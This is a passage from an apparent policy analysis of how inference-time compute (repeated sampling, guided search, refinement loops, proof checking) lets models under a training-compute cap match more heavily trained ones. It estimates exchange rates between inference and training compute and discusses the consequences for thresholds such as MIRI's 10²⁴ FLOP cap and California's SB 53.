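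Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to submitting a faulty program. With that penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is more likely to be faulty.

Adding checkers helps little if they all make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority verdict raises the ceiling only if it increases the pass rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. It did the opposite on MATH-500, though not on a set of difficult science questions.

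Rejecting right answers is a less serious fault in a checker because the user can keep sampling until one passes. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected some solutions known to be correct, and repeated sampling still worked. It fails if the checker rejects every answer, as checkers written by AI models often do. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a batch of 222 such checkers, of which 68 to 75 rejected every answer, depending on the set-up.

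### Searching through partial answers

Repeated sampling uses as much computation on a hopeless attempt as on a promising one. *Guided search* scores partial answers and uses the remaining computation to continue the highest-scoring ones. Snell, Lee and colleagues (*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, 2024) studied *beam search*, a common version, using one of Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH. They first trained a scoring model to estimate, after each step of a solution, how likely the PaLM model was to reach the right answer from there. To get training data, they had the PaLM model continue many times from each step and recorded how often it reached the right answer.

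With 16 candidates and four continuations of each survivor, beam search works like this:

1. Sample 16 versions of the first step of a solution.
2. Score each one with the scoring model.
3. Keep the four with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Sample four possible next steps for each survivor, which gives 16 longer partial solutions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are complete or the search has run for 40 rounds.
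6. Add up the scores of the finished solutions that reach the same answer, and submit the answer with the highest total.

A more elaborate version, *lookahead search*, generates a few further steps before scoring each candidate. It is a simplified form of Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo Zero used.

At small budgets, beam search clearly beat sampling complete solutions and scoring them at the end. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 samples, and it often did worse than sampling. For the same amount of computation, lookahead search generally did worst. Snell and colleagues think the more intensive searches were exploiting errors in the scoring model. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

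The results also depended on how hard the questions were. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, more computation made beam search worse. On the next two, beam search consistently beat plain sampling, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. Choosing the best method for each level roughly matched the results of plain sampling while using a quarter of the computation, for example 16 samples instead of 64. This comparison doesn't count the 2,048 attempts per question used to measure difficulty.

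*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that guided search, with a well-chosen method, let a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. The best method again varied with the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem.

A commenter on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that search raises scores immediately, but that the gains then level off. A chess program can easily examine more positions per second than a grandmaster, but the commenter argues that it needs a better model to examine the right ones. Snell and colleagues' results on their hardest questions fit this view.

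### o3 and evolutionary search on ARC-AGI

The best-known demonstration of large-scale sampling came in December 2024, when the nonprofit ARC Prize ran OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles from its ARC-AGI test, with two sample sizes (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

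| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

ARC Prize later recalculated the costs at o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, so the larger figure is higher than the $3,000 in early reports.

Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, but the larger run took 171 times as many samples. The extra samples added 12 percentage points, or about five for each tenfold increase in computation.

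OpenAI did not explain at the time how the system combined its samples. ARC Prize speculated that o3 searched over chains of thought with the help of an evaluator model, while Interconnects attributes the top scores to parallel attempts. Because the samples were equally long in both runs, parallel attempts seem the more likely explanation, at least for the difference between the runs.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, so the scores partly reflect training on similar puzzles. The o3 that it released the following April scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI had changed the model, its training data and the available inference compute at once, so we can't tell from the drop how much the sampling had contributed.

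ARC puzzles also suit *evolutionary search*, which revises complete answers, whereas beam search extends partial ones. The model writes a batch of candidate programs for transforming the grids, and software runs each one on the example pairs. The model then edits the most successful candidates based on their errors, and the software scores the new versions. This repeats until a program reproduces every example. A program that fits all the examples can still fail on the new grid, but few wrong rules fit several pairs.

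Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call such procedures "refinement loops" and consider them the main development of 2025. They verified one that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, it raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The score rose about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in cost, a steeper gain than o3's, although the puzzles and starting scores differ.

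An unreliable checker can do more damage in evolutionary search than in repeated sampling, because a wrong candidate that passes becomes the starting point for later ones. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of AI-driven discovery, calls this a contamination trap, in which the system keeps regenerating and reinforcing the same error.

### Proof checkers and the mathematics of 2026

In formal mathematics, *b* is practically zero. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check them. As Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. Any answer that passes such a checker is right, however small *p* is, so a developer can run a vast search without sorting real successes from false ones.

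*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports that AI systems have recently solved dozens of open mathematical problems, alone or with people. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026. It had run 10,000 agents for 88 hours (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*). Formal verification took another 17 hours (Cole, 2026, *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*).

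OpenAI does not seem to have published a figure in tokens or FLOP, but we can make a rough guess. If every agent had written 100 tokens per second throughout, about the speed of Anthropic's best public model, together they would have written 3 × 10¹¹ tokens. If the model had 100 billion active parameters, a number chosen only for illustration, writing them would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. This is about 6% of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI would cap training. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

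There seems to be no public figure for the compute used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several Lean checkers had confirmed every step. No human referee could have read a proof that long, so the result would have been of little use without a proof checker.

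The volume of computation doesn't fully explain the result. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Even a perfect checker also doesn't raise *p*. If a model had a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a proof on each attempt, a search would need about a billion attempts, so better models matter even where checking takes no compute.

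Lean cannot check whether a proof establishes the theorem people care about. Yates notes that experts still have to compare the formal statement with the original conjecture. This is much less work than checking the proof, which they can leave to the computer.

### Where checking is cheap and reliable

Tests of computer programs are less reliable than proof checkers. They cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and some can pass a program on one run and fail it on another. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had such tests. Tests still take little compute to run, and more thorough ones lower *b*.

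An attack on a test machine usually succeeds or fails within seconds. In biology and engineering, an experiment may give an equally clear result but take weeks. *NOVA* shows that when checking a candidate requires far more resources than generating it, checking limits the pace of discovery. Extra inference compute then mostly adds to the candidates waiting for laboratory testing, unless the model can also use it to choose better experiments.

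For essays, political strategy and medical advice, the user has to rely on votes, human opinion or AI judges to choose among answers, and more samples soon stop helping. A model below a training cap could therefore gain far more from sampling when it looks for software vulnerabilities than when it advises a patient. A single conversion rate between training and inference compute would hide that difference.

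Developers can make more tasks checkable. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean so that a proof checker can replace human judgement. Chollet and colleagues think that AI can already automate tasks reliably if the training data cover the subject and the task gives verifiable feedback. But building a checker is expensive, specialised work, and they expect developers to build checkers first for the problems that matter most and cost least to check.

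## How much training compute inference can replace

A developer who stays under a training cap can try to compensate by using more inference compute. How well this works depends partly on the *exchange rate*, the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute at equal performance. At an exchange rate of 1.4, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute for equal performance, because 10¹·⁴ is about 25.

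### Curves of equal capability

We can plot training compute on the horizontal axis of a graph and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. All the combinations that reach a given score on a test form a curve of equal capability. Curves for higher scores lie further up and to the right.

Each curve looks roughly like an L. It is almost vertical on the left because a model with too little training plateaus below the chosen score, however much inference it uses. It is almost horizontal along the bottom because a very well-trained model reaches the score with one short answer, and more training can't reduce its inference below that.

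Training and inference can replace each other only near the bend in the tradeoff curve, where the slope gives the exchange rate between them. The width of the bend, or *span*, limits how much training compute inference can save. If the span is one order of magnitude, extra inference can't make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform better than one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, however good the exchange rate.

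### Estimates from before reasoning models

An early measurement came from Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained AlphaZero programs to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero uses a neural network to guide a tree search, so Jones could vary how many positions a trained program searched before each move. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in search, down to a minimum of one position. The exchange rate was about 1.2, the base-10 logarithm of 15.

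Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiments in 2023 for Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They found that the amount of search compute needed to replace a given amount of training compute depended on how well the program already played. Among weak players, 1.6 orders of magnitude of search replaced one order of magnitude of training. Near perfect play, 1.1 orders of magnitude of search replaced 1.6 of training, or about 0.7 per order of magnitude of training, because larger networks could not play that well without search. At perfect play, there was no longer a tradeoff between search and training.

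Villalobos and Atkinson also analysed published results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote many candidate programs for each programming problem. When AlphaCode could submit only ten candidates, about 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced one order of magnitude of training compute, and adding more inference could not replace any more training. When any correct candidate counted, as with a perfect checker, their fitted curve implied that six orders of magnitude of inference compute could replace four of training compute. They had little confidence in that figure because they had extended the curve over twice the range of the data, and because scores on an easier set of mathematics problems levelled off.

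They turned these results into rules of thumb for language models. The last column of the table applies the rules to a model at MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training compute saved | Training level a 10²⁴ FLOP model could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10–100 times | about 10 times | 10²⁵ |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier sub-tasks | 100–1,000 times | about 100 times | 10²⁶ |
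| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 100,000–1,000,000 times | 1,000–10,000 times | 10²⁷–10²⁸ |

The exchange rate is between 1 and 2 in every row, but the span grows from one order of magnitude to up to four. The first row excludes tasks that depend on specific facts, presumably because a model can't use reasoning to recover a fact it never learned.

Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell the public models that used little inference compute, which would leave room for other users to add more. Reasoning models have since used some of that room. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pretraining to match o1 on three tests of science and mathematics, though o1's gain came from reinforcement learning as well as longer answers. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter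 model trained on examples of reasoning did better at open-ended mathematics than a 14-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary answers.

### Ord's rule

In February 2025, Ord proposed a simple formula in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10²⁷. The model would be within MIRI's cap and well below the European and Californian thresholds, but it would perform like a model that exceeds all three limits.

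The 0.7 is a rough value within a range that Ord took from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson: an order of magnitude more inference compute is often worth between half an order and a full order of magnitude more pretraining compute. At the ends of that range, the model in the example would reach 10²⁶ or 10²⁸. In the original essay, Ord warned that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training thresholds. In the October 2025 version, Ord keeps the range and the example but drops the formula, and concludes only that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds.

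The example also depends on what counts as the usual amount of inference. If the model normally gives a 500-token answer, 10,000 times as much is 5 million tokens, well within the budgets AISI has tested. If it normally reasons for 50,000 tokens, the same multiple is 500 million tokens, five times AISI's largest budget.

In the first case, inference takes little computation. Under the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 91 billion parameters. Generating 5 million tokens with it takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 15 minutes on one H100 at peak speed. A training run of 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP would take the same chip 20,000 years.

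Under Villalobos and Atkinson's rules of thumb, however, Ord's example works only for some tasks. Saving 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute is far more than they expect for ordinary language tasks, and somewhat more than they expect for step-by-step reasoning. It is feasible only if the user can easily check many attempts.

### An estimate from public test results

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla (August 2026) used the scores of existing models to try to estimate how much training compute inference can replace. He did the project for a fellowship at MIRI, and it does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. He took scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis and most of his training-compute figures from Epoch AI. His main analysis covered four benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (198 difficult science questions), the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents.

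For each benchmark, he sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the model had used, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this for groups of models with similar training compute, which gave him one curve per group. Each group covered half an order of magnitude, and together they ranged from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP. The horizontal distance between two curves at a given score shows how many more tokens the models with less training compute needed to reach that score.

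Ruiloba Portilla reports that, at a score of 70% on GPQA-Diamond, saving one order of magnitude of training compute took about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute. Each order of magnitude of inference compute therefore replaced about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, which matches Ord's rule almost exactly. On the long-document test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

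He also grouped the models by half-year of release. The curves flattened in every period, and the run with the most tokens usually did not score best. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, but they did not consistently gain more from each tenfold increase, and on the AIME they gained steadily less. The best score generally took more tokens in later periods, with the long-document test as the main exception.

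### Checking the exchange rate

The token counts behind the 1.4 figure give 1.16 orders of magnitude instead. The less-trained group needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, 14.4 times the other group's 111,300. The corrected rate is close to Jones's result for Hex and makes inference a slightly better substitute for training than Ord assumed. At this rate, the model in his example would reach 10²⁷·⁴ instead of 10²⁶·⁸, if it did not level off first.

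A second, larger correction is needed because Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, give the standard result that the best model size grows roughly as the square root of training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute is then about 3.2 times smaller and uses about 3.2 times less compute per token. It would write 14.4 times as many tokens but use about 4.6 times as many FLOP, an increase of 0.66 orders of magnitude.

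Real models don't follow the square-root rule closely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. With that difference in size, the exchange rate would be about 1.0. Measured in FLOP, the GPQA-Diamond result therefore suggests a rate between 0.7 and 1.0, which is more favourable to inference than the 1.4 in the study's summary.

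Even the corrected figure comes from one score on one test. The training-compute values for most closed models are estimates, and each group spans half an order of magnitude, which is half the gap that Ruiloba Portilla was trying to measure. The groups also contain different models from different dates. If the models with less training compute in a comparison are newer, better training methods may account for some of the apparent effect of inference.

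The token budgets are also small. The token counts cover the whole test, so if Artificial Analysis asked each question once, the two groups used about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question. The result therefore describes the change from a short answer to a moderately long chain of thought, and can't safely be extended to an agent that uses millions of tokens. Most of the benchmarks cover science, mathematics or other subjects with checkable answers. The data also exclude repeated sampling, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the widest span.

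### Two models from the same family

The gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger one always scored higher in Ruiloba Portilla's data. He then compared how much each model's score rose from low to high reasoning effort.

On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one from each tenfold increase in tokens. The smaller model therefore needs 10⁵·¹⁵, or about 140,000, times as many tokens to match the larger model's gain from a tenfold increase. On tau2-bench, where models handle customer-service requests using tools, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens.

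The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model can do well on easier ones without much further scaling. These results are evidence against a statement in his conclusion that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks. If larger models gain more from inference on hard tasks, a smaller model falls further behind as both use more of it.

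This comparison covers only one pair of models, and two effort settings are too few to show where either curve bends. But the pattern agrees with *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mathematical analysis of sampling several answers and choosing among them with a scoring model. In that analysis, extra inference beats extra training when the scoring model is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

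### Whether training compute sets the ceiling

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that his data weaken Ord's argument. If every model levels off, then training compute limits what inference can add, and going further requires more training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes a stronger version of the claim, that post-training can't bring out an ability the model never acquired in pretraining. On this view, longer reasoning only makes better use of abilities the model already has.

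*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) offers some experimental support. The researchers pretrained models of 10 sizes with 11 compute budgets, then fine-tuned them on puzzles with written-out reasoning. Among models of the same size, those with better pretraining still performed better after fine-tuning. But the largest pretraining budget was only 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 15,000 times less than MIRI's cap.

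Ord accepts much of this. He writes that the most capable models will probably still be those with large amounts of training compute, since they benefit from inference scaling too. But a capped model becomes a concern for a regulator once it can do something dangerous, even if other models are more capable. Training compute may limit what every model can do, and the limit for a 10²⁴ FLOP model may still be too high.

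Plateaus in question-answering tests don't establish how far inference compute can raise performance. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as levelling off when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point to its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of six models had levelled off by 5 million tokens without feedback on whether their answers were right. On 71 cybersecurity challenges where models got that feedback, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that a plateau may come from the test set-up and that a better way of using tokens might remove it.

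AISI found that scores on its cyber tasks rose logarithmically with the token budget, as OpenAI did with o1. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so a weak model may need many times more tokens to catch up with a strong one, even though its scores haven't plateaued.

The point where gains from inference compute plateau can also move after a regulator has set a cap on training compute. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, though o3 was also a better model. If someone finds a better way to organise long searches, users may be able to apply it to existing models.

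A developer can also prepare for heavy inference within a fixed training budget. Roberts and colleagues fitted a formula to 106 small models that accounted for model size, training tokens and the number of samples per question. For a given training budget, the best choice when planning to draw many samples was a much smaller model trained on much more text than usual. A smaller model uses less compute per sample, so it can draw more samples within the same inference budget. Models they trained this way did better than conventional ones with the same inference budget. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, but if the result holds at larger sizes, exchange rates from today's models may understate what a developer could achieve under a cap on training compute.

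On ordinary questions, extra inference compute probably replaces about one order of magnitude of training compute for a model under a training cap, and perhaps two when the problem breaks down into steps. Nobody has shown a general gain of three orders of magnitude, but a gain that large remains possible on tasks where software can check each attempt, such as writing exploits or formal proofs.

### Fewer copies at a higher price

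Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a developer pays for training once but for inference on every task, so inference compute per task can grow only until the model costs too much to be useful.

The chips that trained a model can run many copies of it once training ends. Ord cites an estimate of "millions" of copies by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If each copy uses 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only one hundredth as many, so two million copies would become 20,000. The developer could instead keep the same number of copies, each working 100 times more slowly.

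Ord compares the reduced number of copies with the number an equally capable model could run if it had gained its ability through pretraining. This slightly overstates the loss, because the other model would be larger and need more compute to run. By Ord's own rule, 100 times the inference is worth 1.4 orders of magnitude of training compute, which would make the other model about five times larger under the square-root rule. The same chips could then run about a twentieth as many copies of the inference-scaled model as of the other model, rather than a hundredth.

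Either way, each answer costs more. Ord thinks the first AI systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do. Governments and safety researchers could then study such systems before companies could afford to use them widely. This delay might be short. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that pace, if the number of copies that could be run fell a hundredfold, it would recover in about three years.

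For a small number of tasks, however, scaling inference takes much less compute than scaling training. In Ord's example, the 10²⁴ FLOP model uses about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per question, roughly 400 times as much as a compute-optimal 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP model would use for a 500-token answer. But the larger model takes about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP more to train, so it would use less compute overall only after answering about 700 million questions.

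A user can also use extra inference compute only on the questions that need it. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on an intuitive one. Scaling up pretraining doesn't allow this, because a larger model uses more compute on every question.

Having fewer copies matters most for uses that need many of them, such as replacing much of a workforce. It may also slow the automation of AI research, which is MIRI's main concern, if automating that research takes thousands of copies working for months. But Villalobos and Atkinson warned in 2023 that AI companies might use inference-scaled models to speed up their own research, and such a company could afford prices that ordinary customers could not.

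Ord argues that heavy reliance on inference makes a stolen or freely downloadable model less useful to a business, which would still have to pay to run it at scale. Someone planning an attack, however, may need to run very few copies. A thief who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon has only a few questions, and with inference scaling, more models could answer them well enough. But checking those answers takes a laboratory, so extra inference may be more useful for breaking into a computer network, where one success may be enough.

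## How much of the gain a training cap would have caught

Reasoning models improved on earlier ones through both extra training and extra inference. A cap on total training compute covers the reinforcement learning that taught them to reason, but not the tokens they write when they answer. A limit on pretraining alone covers neither. How much of the gain a cap on total training compute would have caught therefore depends on how much came from reinforcement learning rather than from longer answers.

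### Ord's decomposition

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that training and inference contributed about equally to the gain. They credited training with a reasoning model's improvement over its predecessor with thinking turned off, and inference with the rest. But even with thinking off, the reasoning model wrote out about twice as much working as its predecessor, so part of the gain they credited to training came from inference.

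In October 2025, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used Epoch AI's data to remove this overlap. He compared the two Claude Sonnet models discussed earlier, on the assumption that 3.6 was the base from which Anthropic built the reasoning model 3.7. His method has three steps:

1. Plot the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used, on a logarithmic axis, and draw a line through the points.
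2. Read off the line's height at the number of tokens the base model used. The gap between that height and the base model's own score is the gain from training.
3. Follow the line up to the reasoning model's largest token budget. The rise along the way is the gain from inference.

On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark (level 5), the reasoning model scored 6 percentage points higher than the base model at equal token use. Letting it reason for up to 30 times as long added another 28 points. The extra inference therefore accounted for 28 of the 34 points gained, or 82%.

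| Benchmark | Gain at equal token use, points | Further gain from longer reasoning, points | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 92% figure is probably too high because, as Ord accepts, a straight line fits poorly near the bottom of the scale. He reports that with any S-shaped curve, inference still contributes much more than training.

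The shares also depend on the order in which the steps are added. Ord adds the training first and the long chains second. In the opposite order, the base model would use chains 30 times as long without having learned how, and would probably gain little. Almost all of the 34 points would then count as a gain from training. The 82% is best read as the share of the improvement that disappears if the reasoning model has to keep its answers as short as its predecessor's.

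A cap would probably not have caught even the part of the gain that came from training, because that training took so little compute. Ord (2025) estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the first reasoning models used about 1.01 times as much total training compute as their base models. At MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the extra 1% is 10²² FLOP, and a developer could stay under the limit by pretraining on 1% less text.

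Improving a model through reinforcement learning no longer takes so little compute. Ord calculates from OpenAI's o1 charts that reinforcement learning compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute to produce the same gain. A gain on the AIME that took 100 times as much inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, which improved performance about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. In Ord's illustration, that tenfold increase raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, so the gain still took little extra compute at that point.

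While reinforcement learning uses far less compute than pretraining, scaling it up adds little to total training compute. Once the two use equal amounts, as they reportedly did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A cap on total training compute would catch that increase, but would have missed nearly all of the earlier growth in reinforcement learning.

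### Larger tasks and mixed comparisons

Redwood Research doubts that inference scaling explains most of the recent progress. It counts a gain as inference scaling only if the cost has risen relative to what a person would be paid for the same task, not if the task has just got larger.

Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 did not raise the cost of inference relative to human cost. A likely exception is the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where it thinks developers found ways to use far more inference relative to human cost. This is Redwood's judgement, since the charts that accompany the argument use invented data. One reader proposed testing it by checking whether inference costs double faster than the length of task that models can complete.

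This objection mostly doesn't apply to Ord's three benchmarks. Both models answer the same questions, which would take a person the same time to answer, so using 30 times as many tokens is inference scaling by Redwood's definition too. The objection does count against applying the 82% to agents, whose tasks have been getting longer. If Redwood is right about agents, much of their progress came from something developers did in training. A training cap might not have caught that progress, because a cap counts only FLOP and the change in training may not have required more.

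Another objection, from a commenter on Ord's essay, is that developers change the base model, the post-training and the test settings between releases, so one public comparison can't establish a general law. Separating the causes would require testing several generations of models at fixed token budgets. Ord had already conceded part of this. He wanted to repeat the analysis on later reasoning models but couldn't, because other improvements between releases would have inflated the apparent gain from reinforcement learning.

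Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* faces the same difficulty in explaining whole trends. Capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared, but developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning tokens within the same few months. An index built from the WeirdML V2 coding tests showed no acceleration. In these tests, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such conditions, but the conditions may also limit how much extra inference can help.

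The timing suggests that the combination matters. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's only in late 2025. The writer suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later. Even if so, the dates can't show how much of either speed-up came from training and how much from the longer answers that training made possible.

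### Equal pretraining loss, unequal ability

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of their models, which made one of the hidden variables visible. To calculate loss, a developer gives the model unseen text and records the probability *p* that it assigns to each token that actually comes next:

loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = *e*^loss

Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase. If its figures are natural logarithms per token, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. The loss is that of the model just after pretraining, so later reinforcement learning can't affect it. A chain of thought doesn't lower it either.

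Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared these losses with a measure of overall ability in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table gives the figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post.

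| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but o3's capability score was 22 points higher. GPT-4.5, a larger model without o3's reasoning training, predicted text clearly better than either but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. A cap on training FLOP might well have done the same, if o3's reinforcement learning used as little compute as Ord believes.

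Ord assumes that Anthropic built Sonnet 3.7 on the same base model as Sonnet 3.6. The Claude figures support this, because the two models have the same loss, as they should if they share a base. This doesn't prove the assumption, since different bases could also happen to have equal losses.

Kaplan uses the comparison to show what reinforcement learning adds. But o1 and o3 also write long chains of thought before they answer, and GPT-4o does not, so the scores don't show how much of the 22-point gain came from better reasoning at a given length and how much from greater length. They also don't show how much came from more reinforcement learning and how much from better methods and data. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which makes comparisons between the companies even less reliable. Separating the effect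 of length would require running GPT-4o, o1 and o3 on the whole index at the same series of token budgets, as Ord did for Sonnet on three tests.

### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan also disclosed in the post that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them with much less. These include models that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and other post-training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that "most" leaves room for exceptions. The largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, and so may Opus 5.5.

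California's SB 53 and New York's frontier AI law both set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, so some of the most capable models of 2026 would fall below it, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has concluded. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes the company trains more efficiently than they do.

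Anthropic credits better algorithms for the gain, so a cap on training compute would be growing less effective even if nobody used extra inference compute. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A limit on the size of a single training run doesn't restrict the experiments that lead up to it.

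MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶ and would probably have forbidden these models. But if efficiency triples every year, the rate MIRI cites, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The many Claude models that used much less than 10²⁶ FLOP could be reproduced under the cap sooner.

Better algorithms and more inference partly overlap as explanations. A training method that teaches a model to use longer chains of reasoning counts as an algorithmic improvement, but users get the benefit only if they pay for the extra tokens. In its statement, Anthropic doesn't divide its progress between such methods and those that make a model better at a fixed answer length.

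### Limits based on perplexity
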